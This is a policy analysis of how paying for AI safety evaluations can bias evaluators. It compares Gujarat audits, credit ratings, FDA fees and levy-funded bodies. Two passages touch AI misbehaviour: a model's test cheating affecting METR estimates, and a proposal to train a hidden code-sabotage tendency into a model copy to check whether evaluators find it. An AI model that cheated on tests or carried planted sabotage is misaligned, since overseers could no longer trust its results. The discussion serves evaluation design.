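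The risk to its reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen honest, even though it was a very large firm with many clients to lose. US regulators found that it had conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues. The Enron scandal followed, and the market eventually punished Andersen, but too late for investors who had relied on its reports. One firm's failure doesn't prove that reputation fails on average, but it does show that the threat of a very large loss can be insufficient when the chance of being caught seems small or the people doing the audit don't think they are doing anything wrong.

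Reputation is probably an even weaker safeguard in AI evaluation. Arruñada accepts that an auditor with only one client may be more willing to compromise, and considers a diverse set of clients the main private safeguard. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't diversify much. He also points out that a company in trouble would prefer an auditor who depends on it but seems independent to outsiders. A developer with something serious to hide may therefore no longer want a candid evaluator.

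Exposure is also less likely. Bankruptcy often exposes false accounts, but a dangerous capability may never cause a visible disaster, or may cause one that investigators can't trace to a particular evaluation. Brundage and colleagues observe that confidential contracts and missing details about methods make it almost impossible for outsiders to verify many AI evaluations, which keeps q low.

Reputation should deter bias best when an evaluator's other funders value candour. METR's donors fund it to produce assessments that people can trust, so METR could lose far more if it were caught favouring a developer than the developer could offer it. Donors can also create bias. If they give more after alarming findings, an evaluator gains by exaggerating, and the inequality between the gain from bias and the loss from exposure then applies to overstatement as well as leniency.

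### Pressure through public budgets

When an evaluator is publicly funded, the pressure comes from legislators and ministers. It mostly affects which risks the evaluator studies, the tone of reports that might embarrass the government, and whether the programme continues, because politicians rarely have a reason to care how one model scored on one test.

Pressure over which topics to study is particularly hard to resist. Suppose a public body spends $5 million a year on grants for AI evaluation and thinks a study of a politically unpopular subject would create a 10% chance of losing three years of that money. The expected cost is $1.5 million. If the body drops the study, it publishes nothing false that anyone could expose, so qL is close to zero. Even a small, unspoken threat can then be enough to make it drop the study. An independent evaluator may feel this pressure only indirectly, when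 the body that awards its grant stops inviting proposals on the subject.

A payer can also influence an evaluator's tone. A government that wants to attract AI investment may prefer reassuring language, while one seeking new powers over the industry may prefer alarming language. An evaluator can suit either preference without changing any numbers, by choosing what to put in the summary.

Uncertainty about renewal harms an evaluator's work even when there is no political intent behind it. An evaluator that can't count on next year's money will hesitate to hire specialists or begin a long study, and may choose projects that produce results before the next budget. Private contracts create the same problem, but a single budget decision can affect every evaluator that relies on public grants.

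Companies can also influence a public body through politicians. In June 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, proposed to ban auditors from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied against the proposal and sharply increased their political donations. Members of Congress then pressed the SEC and its chairman, Arthur Levitt, to adopt much weaker rules, as Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recount. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Congress also sets the SEC's budget, so its members' objections carry extra weight even when no one mentions money.

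Moore, Tetlock and colleagues see this episode as part of a cycle. Organised interests win favourable rules while few people are watching, go too far and provoke a backlash, then rebuild their influence once the outrage fades. Congress passed much stricter legislation in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom, which had both published false accounts, collapsed. If AI follows the same pattern, public money for evaluators will be easiest to win just after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. It will be harder to keep several budgets later, when developers still care a great deal about evaluation but most voters have stopped thinking about it.

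*Key Institutional Considerations* observes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. It suggests that the body overseeing evaluators may need insulation from political shifts and funding restrictions. But insulation also makes it harder for elected politicians to end a programme for legitimate reasons, such as waste or poor performance.

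### Why developers should still bear the cost

Taxpayers need not pay for everything. *Key Institutional Considerations* concludes that AI companies, which create the risk and profit from it, should pay for verification. It draws on the economist Steven Shavell's 1983 analysis of safety regulation, which argued that people who carry out a risky activity usually know more about its dangers than anyone else, but may invest too little in understanding or reducing them. Similarly, drug companies in the United States have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the government's review of their clinical trials.

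This is a good argument about who should pay, but it doesn't require developers to choose the evaluator. Developers may pass some of a levy on to customers through higher prices, but people who use AI would still pay more of it than those who don't.

A flat fee does little to make a developer more careful, though, because the developer pays the same whether its model is safe or dangerous. The incentive has to come from the consequences of a bad finding, such as lost customers, a delayed release or a larger fee for a riskier system. Shavell's point about knowledge supports access as well as payment. If developers know most about the danger, evaluators need to be able to learn what they know.

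### What each way of paying leaves in place

When a developer hires its evaluator, it can choose a lenient one and reward leniency, even if the law requires the evaluation. Gifts remove the threat of a lost fee, but the developer can still refuse to work with an evaluator it dislikes. A voluntary pooled fund can also stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator if they can't veto the fund's choice, but large contributors can still threaten to leave. A compulsory levy removes that threat, but companies can lobby whoever sets it. Public grants leave the evaluator exposed to the budget pressures described above.

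Under any of these arrangements, the developer can still control access, which may be enough to restore the original problem. In the invented example, a fund could reduce p to zero while a critical report carried a 25% chance that the developer would restrict the evaluator's future access. That restriction would cost the evaluator $6 million in work for other funders, so candour would have an expected cost of $1.5 million, while leniency would still cost $1 million.

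Brundage and colleagues note that other fields partly limit such pressure with mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight. A funding body could help by refusing to pay for an evaluation until the developer has agreed to the access the evaluation needs. That works only if the developer wants the evaluation or the law requires it. Otherwise the developer can decline, and the evaluation can't be carried out even though there is money for it.

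## Experiments and statistical studies of who pays the assessor

The theory explains why a payer might influence an assessor, but not how large the effect is or how much a different payer would help. Researchers have tried to measure both in other fields. The most relevant study for a pooled fund is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes the old system of environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat and an experiment that changed it.

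### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began to require an annual audit of factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. To guard against bias, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

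The safeguards did little. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. Factories that disclosed their payments had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A factory that wanted a clean report could choose an auditor known for leniency, who could also charge less because inventing a reading costs almost nothing. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

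The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their measurements could be checked.

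In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. In terms of the inequality in the previous section, the experiment removed a candid auditor's risk of losing the client and raised a lenient auditor's risk of exposure.

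Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows how far auditors understated readings on average, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
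|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler), but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, which made the factories look compliant without suspiciously low readings.

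The reform cut the rate of false reports by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at factories in the reformed system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. A firm that measures pollution properly at one factory and invents a figure for another in the same season probably knows the figure is false. The Gujarat reform may therefore have fixed mainly deliberate misreporting. It is weaker evidence about professionals who sincerely convince themselves of a favourable conclusion, the unconscious bias that some argue is more common.

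Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this gap. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the gap shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

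The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. Those factories had more reason to respond to the more honest audits, because a bad result was much more likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

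Duflo and her co-authors tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. Those figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and omit some of the cost of reducing it. The study also lasted only two years, and the authors warn that auditors and the people re-checking their work might eventually collude.

### How much the pool itself contributed

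The researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show what pooled payment would have done alone. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work on their own.

If a pool had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, factories could have kept shopping for lenient ones. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to do the work. Repeat measurements would have deterred false reports less if a reputation for leniency still won auditors customers. Higher pay without checking would have given auditors more money to keep or share with the factory.

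There is some evidence that two parts of the reform, re-checks and pay for accuracy, improved auditors' reporting, but it does not isolate the effect of the pool. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second. That timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at once, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Audit firms also reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a recent re-check, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too.

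An AI fund that pooled developers' money without re-checking any evaluations would therefore lack part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. Developers could also threaten to withdraw their contributions, which no factory could do in the experiment because the researchers raised the pool's money themselves. The results support separating an auditor's income from the company under audit, but they provide no evidence on whether companies that finance a pool could influence it.

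### Laboratory experiments on hiring power

Laboratory experiments can change who hires the auditor while holding the rest of the market constant. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor in experimental markets. They could measure violations of independence directly. This is rarely possible with real audits because an outsider can't easily tell a dishonest report from an honest mistake.

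Moving this power from managers to investors significantly reduced the share of violations. It also seems to have increased participants' total gains from the market, rather than only shifting money from managers to investors. The result is consistent with the experiment with former Arthur Andersen auditors, who were less likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined that an investor had hired them.

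Investors are a favourable case because they lose money when an auditor misleads them, which gives them a direct reason to hire a candid one. The people who would be harmed by a dangerous AI model can't jointly hire its evaluator, so a public body or fund manager without that personal stake would have to choose for them.

Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, designed markets that look more like a fund. In some of them, an independent third party hired the auditor instead of the manager doing so. They also varied whether the auditor was explicitly told that it was working on the investors' behalf. This second variation is useful because an auditor that no longer depends on the manager may still not know clearly whom it should serve. An AI fund could address this at almost no cost by naming the public as the client in every contract.

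Changing who formally hires the assessor can also leave the old payer in control. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, regulators proposed requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, or at least to invite competing bids. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) points out that these rules may not work if managers still have substantial influence over the choice of auditor. The same would be true of a fund for AI evaluators that officially chose each evaluator but let the developer draw up the shortlist.

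Experimental markets are much simpler than real ones. Participants have no careers to protect and no colleagues at the client's office, and they deal with one another only briefly. These experiments are good evidence that hiring power can change behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is in AI evaluation.

### Credit ratings under different payers

A credit rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. Agencies have charged either the issuer, which is the company borrowing the money, or the investors who use the ratings. Researchers can compare real ratings made under each payment model, but agencies were not randomly assigned to them. Agencies that charge issuers may differ from those that charge investors in their methods or customers, and an agency may change its payment model just as the economy changes.

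*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) avoids much of this problem by comparing Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it switched to charging issuers, then rose until the two no longer differed.

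Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in borrowers' quality can't easily explain why the gap between their ratings closed. S&P could still have changed its methods in 1974 for an unrelated reason, so Jiang and his co-authors checked which ratings rose. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general change in methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

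Jiang and colleagues estimated a modest average increase of about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. In Gujarat, auditors falsely passed 29% of all readings, which suggests that who pays matters much more in some markets than in others. Investors could compare both agencies' ratings of the same bond, so an agency that strayed far from its rival would have had to explain the difference. A factory in Gujarat had only one auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's figures.

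Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict when investors paid it. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides better evidence on accuracy because it compares ratings with later defaults. Companies that had dealt with an agency for longer received better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency.

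Mählmann adjusted for observable differences between companies, but unobserved ones may remain. Investors seem to have noticed the bias and partly corrected for it, since they paid less for the bonds of companies with long relationships with their rating agency than the ratings alone would justify. Readers of an AI evaluation have no comparable price from which to tell that other people doubt it.

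Duflo and her co-authors mention two further studies. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared the ratings that issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies gave the same companies. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A permanent difference in the agencies' methods does not readily explain this pattern, though it could explain an average gap.

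Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one rating agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so this is evidence more about closeness to the business than about who pays. It suggests that an AI evaluator could benefit from having staff with no contact with the developer review a report before publication.

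Investors who pay for ratings can bias them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings depended on the position of the investor who was paying. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a higher rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply benefits from a lower rating. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who would be harder to fool.

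This finding suggests that replacing developers with other interested payers may also bias assessments. Even an insurer, which needs accurate estimates for its own use, may prefer a reassuring public report once it has covered a developer, or an alarming one if it wants to justify higher premiums. A fund with several kinds of contributor would be less influenced by any one of these preferences, especially if outside experts could examine the evidence behind each report.

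### Drug-review fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, those companies help pay for its reviews. The programme also came with deadlines, which after a 1997 revision were ten months for a standard application and six months for a priority one. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA promised to meet them for 90% of new drugs, though no law required it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

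Critics feared that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, so the fees avoid the most obvious danger of the developer-pays model. But the FDA's budget could still come to depend so heavily on the industry as a whole that officials would hesitate to displease it.

In the best-known study of the programme's safety effects, *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time and scrutiny. Their data covered approval times for all "new molecular entities", or drugs with a new active ingredient, that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

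This comparison neither confirms nor refutes the critics' fear about industry fees, because under the 1992 law fees helped pay for both the reviews that ended just before a deadline and those that ended at other times. If dependence on fees had made every reviewer slightly more lenient, it would have affected both groups, and the difference between them would not reveal it. The results are evidence that a deadline can harm a review even when the assessor has more money than before.

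Comparing drug safety before and after 1992 wouldn't isolate the effect of the fees either, because the deadlines began at the same time. A better test would compare reviews with the same deadline and number of staff but different sources of money.

Even the effect of deadlines is disputed. Complicated drugs might take ten months to review, compared with seven for straightforward ones, and cause more safety problems whatever the reviewers do. Approvals near a ten-month deadline would then look more dangerous even if nobody had rushed. The FDA rejected the finding, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal when the study came out.

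Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and his co-authors as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". They thought this would keep reviews equally efficient without the added risk. Their criticism was therefore compatible with fees that paid for more reviewers, and they did not conclude that the FDA should have less money. Faster reviews also get effective drugs to patients sooner, a benefit that a count of safety problems leaves out.

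AI evaluators already work much faster than drug reviewers. Brundage and colleagues say that developers rarely give evaluators more than a few weeks for an assessment and often give them only days. A levy could pay for larger teams, but the developers paying it might ask in return for guaranteed turnaround times, so that evaluations never delay a release. The drug-review evidence is contested, but it is a reason for a fund to promise developers adequate staffing rather than a decision by a fixed date.

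### Applying the results to AI evaluators

None of these studies tested AI evaluators. Results from other fields make it likely that a developer's power to choose and pay its evaluator affects the evaluation, but the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

The repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. An engineering college could return to the same outlet within days, measure the same pollutants with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests come close to this, because a second team can rerun automatically scored tasks if it has the same model version and settings. But small differences in setup can change the results substantially, as Brundage and his co-authors note, and evaluators often rely on private prompts or specialists whose work nobody else can easily repeat. Developers also sometimes update a model during an evaluation,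 so the second team ends up testing a different version.

Judgements about risk are even harder to check. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how METR treated cheating. Two honest evaluators could disagree about which estimate to emphasise, and disagree even more about whether the model was safe to release. A fund can't determine by measurement which of them is right. A search that finds no dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that there is none, so a second search that also finds none provides only limited reassurance.

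Paying AI evaluators for accuracy is risky if accuracy is judged by agreement with a second evaluator. In Gujarat, auditors earned more for matching an independent measurement of a physical quantity. AI evaluators paid to match another evaluator's opinion could earn more by predicting that opinion, and might then have a financial reason to leave out an unusual but correct warning. A fund could safely reward accurate reporting of what an evaluator did and observed, but it should be much more cautious about rewarding agreement on what the observations mean.

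Planting a known fault may partly substitute for repeat measurement. Duflo and her co-authors cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change. A fund could similarly ask a developer to train a fault into a copy of a model, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, without telling the evaluator. The fund would then know at least one correct answer. The test would require the developer's cooperation, and a planted fault might be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but it would still help the fund distinguish weak methods from honest disagreement.

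Random assignment would also be harder with AI evaluators, which are fewer and more specialised than the audit firms in Gujarat. More firms applied to join the reformed system there than it needed, and any of them could take the required samples. Duflo and her co-authors suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn the client's business, as AI evaluators often must. Mählmann's results give some reason for caution about long relationships, though the companies in his study were customers of the agency. A fund could assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term and then replace it, whether or not the developer wanted to keep it.

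Payment reform did not fix low participation in Gujarat. A factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet only about 70% of those in the reformed system filed a report in either year, a similar share to factories outside it. Some of the rest had closed or were exempt, but others took the risk. An AI fund would usually have no such penalty to enforce participation. It would also need someone to act on its evaluators' reports, since the factories in Gujarat that reduced their pollution were mostly those facing the harshest penalties.

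A new AI fund could produce better evidence by running an experiment that compares individual tests. The Gujarat researchers compared hundreds of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Developers already cite enough external evaluations that a few years of them would make a useful sample. The fund could choose the evaluator for a random half of the tests and let developers choose for the rest. A third team could then repeat a sample from both halves without knowing who had chosen the original evaluator. Developers would have to agree to the design before they knew which tests the fund would control.

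## Levy-funded and jointly funded bodies in other fields

The pooled payments in Gujarat lasted two years, and nobody in power tried to take the money away. Bodies in other fields have had to defend similar funding against politicians, regulators and the companies that pay. The five cases below can show how a design fails under pressure, or what kept it going. They are well known partly because people fought over them, and a levy that works quietly for decades leaves few lawsuits or news stories, so the cases can't show how often a design fails. They also can't show what would have happened to the same body if someone else had paid for it.

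| Body or fee | Who pays | How the amount is set | Who approves the budget | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies, investment funds and brokers | The budget, divided mainly by market value | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC each year; Congress by changing the law |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The Federal Reserve | The director's request, up to a legal ceiling | The director | The director; Congress by changing the law |
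| EU supervisory fee | Very large online platforms and search engines | The cost of supervision, divided by number of users, with a ceiling based on profit | The European Commission | The Commission; EU lawmakers by changing the law |
| Health Effects Institute | A US government agency and vehicle makers | About half each, by agreement | The institute's board | Either payer |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Lump sums paid into a trust | The trustees | Meta, by not adding more |

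Only the Health Effects Institute closely resembles a fund that pays outside experts. The other levies and joint funding mostly support bodies that do the supervising or judging themselves.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. It is a private nonprofit corporation that registers, inspects and disciplines these firms and sets standards for their work. It raises the chance that someone will catch a lenient audit, though it does not pay for companies' audits or choose their auditors. A similar body for AI could check evaluators' work without changing who hires them.

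The PCAOB's main income is an annual "accounting support fee". It sets a budget, then divides most of the cost among listed companies by market value. The funding law, which Justia's *15 U.S.C. § 7219* (2021) reproduces, gives the formula:

company's fee = total charged to companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all paying companies)

Companies owe a total of $280.3 million for 2026, so a company with a thousandth of the combined market value would owe about $280,000. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and their share is then based on a tenth of their value. Brokers and dealers pay a total of another $25.7 million, in proportion to their net capital.

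A company that doesn't pay its PCAOB bill within 30 days is charged interest at 6% a year, and its auditor generally may not give its accounts a clean opinion until it pays. Because thousands of companies pay and none can opt out, no single company can threaten the PCAOB's income as a large contributor could threaten a voluntary fund's. Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, but their clients pay most of the cost. The PCAOB can't profit by punishing more firms, because the law requires its fines to go to scholarships for accounting students.

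The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and fee every year, which gives it a great deal of influence. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes almost a year of negotiation. The PCAOB outlined its plans in March 2025, and the SEC gave guidance, reviewed a draft and responded by letter in November. The PCAOB adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

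Congress tried to keep this money out of the federal budget by writing into the funding law that the fees are not public money and that the PCAOB needs no appropriation. But a lapse in the SEC's own appropriations in autumn 2025 delayed its review of the PCAOB's budget. The White House budget office also applied an automatic federal spending cut to the PCAOB, which had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. In 2026 the PCAOB could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025, so these cuts delay spending more than they reduce it.

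#### The attempt to abolish it

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The House of Representatives passed the plan by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, as part of a much larger tax and spending bill (Blocker, 2025, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*). The SEC would not have been allowed to collect the accounting support fee, which paid for the PCAOB's work. A Senate draft would also have barred the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025).

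The bill was moving through a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass it with a simple majority, but provisions that aren't really about the budget need 60 of the 100 votes. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided that abolishing the PCAOB was a policy change that needed 60 votes, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The plan's supporters did not have that many, and the Senate dropped it.

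Blocker attributes the ruling to doubts about whether abolition would reduce the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that abolition would save $3.2 billion in spending over ten years but lose $3.3 billion in fees. But companies deduct those fees from their taxable income, and after counting the extra tax they would pay, the office estimated a net saving of about $800 million. Doubts about the deficit alone don't explain the ruling very well. On either account, the PCAOB survived because of a Senate rule about one type of bill, and its levy would not have stopped Congress from abolishing it through an ordinary law.

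#### Cuts by its own supervisor

The SEC could change the PCAOB without Congress. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the SEC's power to remove board members. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, told staff in July 2025 that she had been asked to resign, and George Botic became acting chair.

The PCAOB's board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20% that October, but the approved budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The chair's salary would fall from $672,676 to about $323,000. High pay had helped the PCAOB recruit people from the audit firms. METR similarly needs high salaries to compete with AI companies for staff.

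The PCAOB's total budget fell by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million, and the fee fell by 18.4% (SEC, 2026). The cut was smaller in practice, because the new budget was only 3.7% below what the PCAOB expected to spend in 2025, according to Botic in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that he expected the staff to shrink from 864 to 817.

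Board members disagreed about whether the cut was too large. In King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, Christina Ho said that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025 and that there was room to cut more. Kara Stein worried about losing talented staff. If Ho's figure is right, the 2026 budget was still about a quarter larger than the 2022 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

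The change in leadership probably mattered more than the money. On 30 January 2026 SEC officials announced a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, leaving only Botic from the old board. Logothetis had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, a large audit firm that the PCAOB inspects. New administrations often replace board members, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes, but audit firms had also complained that Williams's plans would burden them.

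The new board soon moved in the direction the firms wanted. In June it proposed to rescind some of the quality-control standards adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest firms bring in an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Meanwhile, the SEC was hiring for a new group of its own to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a sign that enforcement might be moving to the SEC, though the SEC had not said so.

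There is a reasonable argument for the SEC's power over the PCAOB's budget. Companies can't refuse to pay the fee, which SEC chairman Paul Atkins says "functions as a tax", so they have a legitimate interest in someone checking how the PCAOB spends it. But the officials who held that power could also replace the board. A levy for AI evaluation could separate the two powers, for example by giving the fund's managers fixed terms that the body approving their budget could not cut short.

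### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The bill that nearly abolished the PCAOB did weaken the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer protection law at banks and other financial companies. Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of asking Congress for money each year.

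The CFPB's director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs from the Federal Reserve, up to a ceiling. The law originally set that ceiling at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted annually, and it came to about $823 million in fiscal year 2025. Banks pay no fee to fund the bureau. The public bears much of the cost indirectly, because the Federal Reserve normally passes its profits to the Treasury.

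Trade groups for payday lenders challenged a CFPB rule on their loans, arguing that the agency's funding arrangement was unconstitutional. They cited the US Constitution's ban on taking money from the Treasury except under "Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on 16 May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*.

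Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The 2010 law named the Federal Reserve's earnings as the source and the CFPB's work as the purpose, and Congress did not have to vote on the money each year. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the arrangement let the CFPB escape Congress's control over spending. The ruling allows Congress to give an agency lasting funding, but it does not stop a later Congress from cutting that funding.

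Congress lowered the CFPB's funding ceiling fourteen months later. A Senate committee first proposed a ceiling of zero. The Trusted Professional reports that the parliamentarian rejected that proposal on the same day as the plan to abolish the PCAOB. Republicans then tried a smaller cut, and the law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lowered the ceiling from 12% to 6.5%. On the 2025 figures, the CFPB's maximum draw fell from $823 million to about $446 million. The two outcomes suggest that shrinking an agency through this budget procedure is easier than abolishing it.

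A director who opposes the CFPB's work can also cut off new funding without any new law. In January 2018 the acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for the next quarter and said the CFPB would use its reserves. Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025 and also runs the White House budget office, likewise requested no money and called the CFPB's balance of about $712 million excessive. The CFPB's leaders then tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and the employees' union took them to court.

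The next dispute was over the meaning of the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the funding law lets the CFPB draw on. In November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that the phrase meant profits rather than income. The Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022, largely because it was paying banks more interest than it earned on its bonds, so on this reading the CFPB had nothing to draw on. A federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, rejected the argument on 30 December, and the CFPB requested money again the next month. The ambiguity had mattered little while the Federal Reserve was profitable. Anyone who ties an evaluation fund to another institution's income should define that income carefully and decide what happens in a year when there is none.

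A bill in the House would end the arrangement. According to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*, it would make the CFPB depend on annual appropriations for the first time and stop it from carrying unspent money into the next year. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 21 on 16 September 2026. Andy Barr, one of its sponsors, complained of the CFPB's "limited accountability", the usual objection to shielding an agency from politics. But the CFPB's protection was weaker than either side sometimes suggested, because its annual income still depended on having a director who wanted the money, even though Congress did not have to vote on it.

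### The European Union's supervisory fee

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, supervised companies pay for their own supervision. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost and bills the companies. It charged about €45 million for 2023, the first year, and about €58 million for 2024.

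The Commission divides the cost in proportion to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. When a company reaches that limit, the others cover the rest of its share.

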